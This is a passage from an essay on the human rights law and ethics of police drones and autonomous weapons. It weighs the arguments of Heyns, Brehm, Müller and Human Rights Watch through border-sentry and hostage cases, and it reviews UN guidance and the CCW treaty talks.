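Gaggioli is much more favourable to what she calls "law enforcement drones". These can issue warnings through loudspeakers and then use pepper spray, plastic balls or a Taser, so an operator can increase force gradually. She sees no inherent reason why they should break the policing rules, but much depends on how police use them. Firing a Taser from a drone at someone officers could arrest peacefully would fail the necessity test, and firing rubber bullets indiscriminately at a rioting crowd would be disproportionate. Saving money or keeping officers safe does not excuse a plan that increases the danger to everyone else.

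Heyns was more doubtful. He asked whether unmanned weapons, even less-lethal ones, should count as lawful police weapons at all. He gave the example of striking mine workers, who could easily regard force from a machine as an affront to their dignity. Gaggioli reports that the South African company Desert Wolf sold 25 of its Skunk riot-control drones to a mining company. Each could fire pepper balls, dye markers and solid plastic balls into a crowd. Enemark reports that police in the Indian city of Lucknow bought five in 2015. He worries that protesters who cannot reach or speak to the officers may become angrier, and that tear gas dropped from a height will affect peaceful people and may cause a stampede.

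Dignity is a weaker ground for a complete ban than Heyns's other concerns. Some people might prefer a warning from a loudspeaker to a line of officers with batons, and whether a drone offends people's dignity seems to depend partly on who is using it and why. The danger of panic is easier to establish and is a stronger reason for police to keep these weapons away from assemblies.

The written rules give little guidance. Under the 1990 Basic Principles, which encourage states to develop less-lethal weapons, states should evaluate these weapons carefully and control their use. The rule on firearms is more detailed. Treaty law requires many states to review new weapons of war. Gaggioli finds no equivalent duty for police weapons, but she thinks states should review them anyway.

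In 2014 Heyns asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene an expert group on less-lethal weapons and unmanned systems in policing. He and another rapporteur repeated the request in 2016, with particular attention to assemblies, and urged "great caution" with remotely controlled weapons at such gatherings. Casey-Maslen reported the request in his guide and agreed that police needed more guidance, because some of the weapons had not existed when the Basic Principles were written.

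In its 2020 guidance on less-lethal weapons, the UN human rights office says that states should authorise weapons that deliver force by remote control only if they can ensure that the intended or ordinary use would comply with human rights law. Enemark complains that the guidance does not explain how police could meet this condition. The criticism is fair, since the condition largely restates the law that police must already obey. But the condition does require a state to make the assessment before it authorises the weapon. A police force that wants a Taser drone would have to say in advance whom it expects to use it on, what the operator will be able to see and who will be close enough to make the arrest.

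## Weapons that decide for themselves when to use force

In Dallas, the police chose when to detonate the robot's bomb. Once someone switches on an autonomous weapon system, however, its software selects a target and applies force with no further human decision. With a remotely operated weapon, a human decides to use force against a particular person at a particular moment. Heyns drew a similar distinction in a 2014 report, part of which appears in the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. He wrote that armed drones have operators on the ground who decide whom to target and when to fire, whereas autonomous weapons would do both without them.

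A drone that takes off, follows a suspect across a city and aims at his chest by itself is still remotely operated if an officer has to press the button to fire, because she makes the decision. A drone that fires when its software detects a gun in someone's hand is autonomous, even if an officer launched it and could call it back. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, objects that autonomy comes in degrees, which would make it very hard to write clear criteria for a ban. He is right about some cases, such as a weapon that gives an officer one second to cancel a shot its software has chosen. She has a veto but no time to check anything. It seems fairer to call that weapon autonomous, because no person has judged whether to shoot.

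### What Casey-Maslen has published on the subject

Casey-Maslen discussed autonomous weapons at the end of his 2012 article on drone strikes, after asking who should be held responsible for an unlawful strike by a piloted drone. He was more worried about drones that chose their own targets, and asked whether the manufacturer or the programmer would be responsible for their unlawful strikes. He did not answer the question, and wrote that there were "far more questions than answers".

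The 2018 book *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* discusses two routes to accountability. Casey-Maslen wrote its chapter on autonomous weapons and international criminal law, under which courts try individuals for war crimes and similar offences, and Stauffer wrote about corporate liability. Casey-Maslen also wrote the chapters on armed unmanned systems in law enforcement and on unmanned weapons and the right to life.

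His 2021 chapter with Heyns, *Autonomous Use of Force*, deals with the subject most directly. According to its published summary, Casey-Maslen and Heyns think autonomous weapons may become commonplace in policing as well as in war. They ask whether anyone can be certain that autonomous force in the conduct of hostilities is "unequivocally negative" for the right to life. The question allows for the possibility that such weapons might sometimes save lives on a battlefield. The summary contains no conclusion about policing, and a brief search found no preview, review or citation that reports one.

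His general rules still give a starting point. Casey-Maslen and Heyns (2021), in *The Use of Force in Law Enforcement*, another chapter of the same book, describe necessity and proportionality as principles that "govern all use of force in law enforcement". It follows, though this is an inference, that a shot fired by police software has to pass the same tests as a shot fired by an officer. Whether it ever could is a further question, on which other writers have said more. (Casey-Maslen's former employer, the Geneva Academy, published two briefings on autonomous weapons, but Nathalie Weizmann and Maya Brehm wrote them.)

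### A separate reason for each use of force

Opponents of autonomous force in policing start from the rule that every use of force needs its own justification. Deciding whether force is justified requires judging how imminent the threat is, whether a milder response would work, and whether the person is surrendering. Opponents hold that a machine cannot or should not make these judgements, and that a human being must answer for the result.

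Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, defends the first step by comparing policing with war. The law of armed conflict sometimes permits "categorical" targeting, in which a soldier may shoot a man because he belongs to the enemy's forces, but human rights law requires police to justify force against the particular individual. Brehm concludes that human rights law leaves extremely little scope for autonomous weapons, and that outside hostilities people must be "continuously and actively (personally) engaged in every instance of force application".

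The rule is hard to dispute, and Casey-Maslen's objection to automatic fire rests on it. But Brehm's demand for continuous engagement goes further than the rule. A commander could follow the rule by working out a reason for shooting one particular man, then leaving a machine to fire ten minutes later.

Müller makes a similar point about war, using the example of Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. A commander lets it fire freely only when fast objects approaching the ship are almost certainly hostile. He suggests that a commander could likewise release an autonomous aircraft over a stretch of ocean that only the enemy's navy is likely to occupy. In both cases, the commander makes the legal judgement in advance by choosing where and when the weapon may operate.

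Police have no equivalent of that stretch of ocean, because anyone may walk down a street, and police may not shoot people just for being in a place, even a building full of criminals. To use Müller's method, a police commander would have to limit the conditions for using force to a known person and a specific act, which rules out most situations where an autonomous weapon would be convenient.

### Can software judge a threat?

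The most detailed account of the judgements involved is Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard law clinic. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign for a treaty against these weapons, so it is arguing for one side. It points out that an officer can use a suspect's tone of voice, facial expression, mental state and demands to decide how dangerous he is. She can also talk to him, and may persuade him to put down a weapon he is holding. A machine might misread these cues, and its presence might change them. Someone facing an armed robot may panic, or may not know how to show it that he is harmless.

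Errors may also affect some people more than others. Software could mistake a cane for a gun, and a deaf man cannot obey a spoken order. Human Rights Watch describes a test of a model that an autonomous weapon could use, in which the model would have applied force to a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair. The model predicted that wheelchairs would move forwards, and more data only increased its confidence in that prediction. In a study of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph, the error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was more than 20 per cent in one system and more than 34 per cent in the other two.

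These results are a good reason to distrust a weapon's average accuracy and to ask how it performs on the people it is likely to encounter. They are weaker evidence that machines will always fail. Human Rights Watch thought it unlikely that any machine could ever read people as well as a human does, a prediction about technology that could turn out to be wrong. It also saw little prospect of a system that could defuse a stand-off. That prediction already looks doubtful, since language models can hold a long conversation, though an armed man might not trust one. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, was more careful and put the matter as a question, "can they do it?"

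Officers make bad judgements too, often because they are frightened. Müller argues that robots do not get angry or afraid, and he quotes a remark that armed robots "can fire second". Human Rights Watch agrees that machines feel neither anger nor fear, but replies that they also lack the ordinary human reluctance to kill.

The argument from fear supports remote control just as well, since a distant operator can also wait for the other person to fire first. Police can therefore have most of this benefit while a person still decides whether to use force. Autonomy mainly adds speed, which matters only when a human operator would react too late.

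A police force would struggle to rely on Müller's argument, because it concerns war and he states that using these weapons outside war "is a crime in any case". He also thought in 2016 that it would be fairly easy for machines to recognise tanks and submarines, but very difficult, for some time, to tell whether an individual was a combatant. The police deal almost entirely with individuals, and have to judge what each one is about to do.

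### Should a machine have this power at all?

Human Rights Watch would still object if machines became very good at deciding when to use force, because it thinks a killing respects human dignity only if whoever decides on it understands the value of a life. Software cannot understand that, and it reduces a person to data points that its developers chose long before. Heyns made the same objection about armed conflict in a 2013 report that Human Rights Watch quotes, writing that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over life and death.

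Many people share this intuition, but it is hard to say how much it should weigh against a life. A hostage might reasonably prefer an accurate machine to a thoughtful officer who fires too late. A frightened policeman who shoots a man in half a second has not done much moral reflection either. Heyns seems to have seen the problem, because he objected in 2013 that autonomous weapons prevent deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". That objection is much weaker where nobody has time to deliberate. Some may still believe that a human should be involved in a killing even when this improves nothing for anyone, and people will differ on whether the law should require it.

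The dignity objection is stronger when there is time for a person to decide. If the police could have an officer decide but use software because it is cheaper, they are treating the suspect's life as not worth an officer's attention.

### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap. The Basic Principles hold superior officers responsible if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were using unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it. An operator might be unable to foresee what an autonomous weapon would do, especially if nobody can trace how its software reaches a result, and could not punish the weapon afterwards. Suing the maker may not help, because American courts generally do not hold defence contractors liable for harm their products cause.

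Müller replies that the law can divide responsibility beforehand. The maker would be responsible for a weapon that falls below technical standards, and the user would be responsible for deploying it in conditions it was not designed for. If both took proper care and someone still dies, he considers the death an accident, like the collapse of a well-built bridge in a flood that no engineer could have expected. He adds that a robot can record everything it detects and does, which would give investigators better evidence than they usually have after a killing in war.

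Müller's division of responsibility answers much of the objection, although the bridge comparison is not entirely convincing, because bridges are not built to kill people. Human Rights Watch treats the weapon as a subordinate who misbehaves, but a commander who deploys a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict has herself done something wrong. A prosecutor could argue that she was reckless to switch it on, without having to show that she foresaw the particular death.

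The state's responsibility is clearer still, although Müller does not discuss it. Under the reasoning in *McCann*, a state that deployed a badly tested weapon could not avoid responsibility by showing that no individual officer was to blame. A victim's family might still see nobody go to prison, but the same can happen when an officer kills an innocent person through an honest and reasonable mistake, so the lack of a prison sentence is a weak reason to ban autonomous weapons in particular.

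### A sentry at a boundary

Brehm gives particular attention to autonomous weapons that guard a perimeter, such as the edge of a military camp. One on a border fence in peacetime might play a recorded warning in two languages and then shoot anyone who keeps walking.

The people who cross might include a smuggler, a refugee who speaks neither language, a deaf man and a child chasing a dog. None of them threatens anyone's life by crossing. The gun shoots anyone past the line, but the law requires a reason for shooting each particular person, so its use fails at the first step of the argument. Better sensors would not help, because the fault is in the instruction, and an officer who followed it would also be acting unlawfully.

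Moving the gun to a prison wall changes little. Even Casey-Maslen's 2016 exception for escaping prisoners requires a grave threat to life, and a gun that detects only movement cannot distinguish a serial killer from a forger. The prison could give the gun facial recognition and link it to prison records, but guards would still have to consider whether they could catch the prisoner. A camera, an alarm and an officer at a screen would let them make that judgment.

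Defenders could propose a narrower sentry that shoots only at someone who is already firing at the guards. The case for this is much stronger, because the threat to life is plain and seconds matter. The machine would still have to detect when the attacker dropped his rifle, and avoid hitting the people behind him. In wartime, a sentry facing ground that only enemy soldiers could enter might be lawful even without this restriction. Müller's argument suits that kind of setting.

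### A hostage-taker who raises his gun

Suppose a man is holding a bank clerk hostage. He is pointing a pistol at the floor and has told the police he will kill her. They have negotiated for three hours. The commander fears that if he raises the pistol, a marksman will react a fraction of a second too late, so she sets up a rifle with a camera and programs it to fire if he lifts the pistol towards the clerk.

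This system avoids most of the objections to the sentry. The commander has identified one man, tried to talk to him and decided which act would show that he was about to kill. The software only has to recognise that act. If it works as she intended, the shot could meet Casey-Maslen's standard for intentional lethal force, because the threat would be imminent and no slower response would save the clerk. She would also clearly be accountable for the condition she chose.

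The weak point is that the same movement can mean different things. The man might lift the pistol to hand it over, or turn towards a noise at the door. A marksman with the same order could see that he was holding it by the barrel, or hear him shout that he was coming out. Engineers could train the software to recognise both signs, but the commander cannot list every innocent reason for raising a gun, and the machine would act on what she understood about the man three hours earlier.

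One remedy would be to let the rifle fire only while an officer holds down a switch. She would watch and listen, and release the switch at any sign of surrender. This comes close to the continuous personal engagement that Brehm asks for, though Brehm could fairly object that the software would still choose the moment to kill. The police would also have to show that a marksman would be too slow, because if he could fire in time, they would have no good reason to take the extra risk.

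The argument against autonomous use of force by police easily rules out the border sentry, but it is harder to apply to the hostage rifle. Ruling out the rifle in every case requires believing either that software will never recognise the decisive movement reliably enough, or that a machine should not make the final decision even when it would save the hostage. The first belief can be judged only by testing actual software, and the second is a moral conviction that Casey-Maslen's three tests do not address.

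### General Comment 36 and the treaty talks

Human Rights Watch reports that the UN Human Rights Committee, in paragraph 65 of its General Comment No. 36, wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions about the right to life. The Committee said that states should not develop them or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with that right. This conditional ban puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, and supporters of the hostage rifle could at least try to meet it.

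The Committee allowed no such exception for protests. In its General Comment No. 37 of 2020, it said that fully autonomous weapons capable of lethal force against participants "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The difference makes sense because a crowd contains peaceful people, violent people and people defending themselves, and a commander cannot reduce it to one known man and one movement. Heyns and Maina Kiai, then the UN rapporteur on freedom of assembly, had already written in 2016 that officers at assemblies should remain personally in control of the release of force.

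The main treaty talks, by contrast, are about war. States have held them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts particular weapons in armed conflict. An expert group known as the GGE on LAWS has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, but words in square brackets at the start of the definition would confine it to the scope of the CCW. The definition also refers only to "lethal" systems, which could leave out a robot with a Taser. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that the draft's requirement of human judgement and control was meant to ensure compliance with humanitarian law.

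Even these limited talks have stalled. The CCW's review conference in November 2026 failed to open treaty negotiations after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Løvold (2026) in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

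Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that also covers policing. It argued that the UN General Assembly was a better place than the CCW to discuss one, because the Assembly can consider human rights and includes states outside the CCW (Human Rights Watch, 2025). But in a 2025 resolution, the Assembly urged the CCW's members to finish their own draft, with a view to future negotiation (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

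A ban on autonomous weapons in war would not necessarily apply to the police. As Casey-Maslen pointed out in 2012, police can lawfully use tear gas and expanding bullets, which states may not use as weapons of war. Heyns warned the General Assembly in 2016 that other UN bodies did not play the same role in domestic policing as they did in armed conflict. He said there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Human Rights Council did not take up autonomous weapons in policing.
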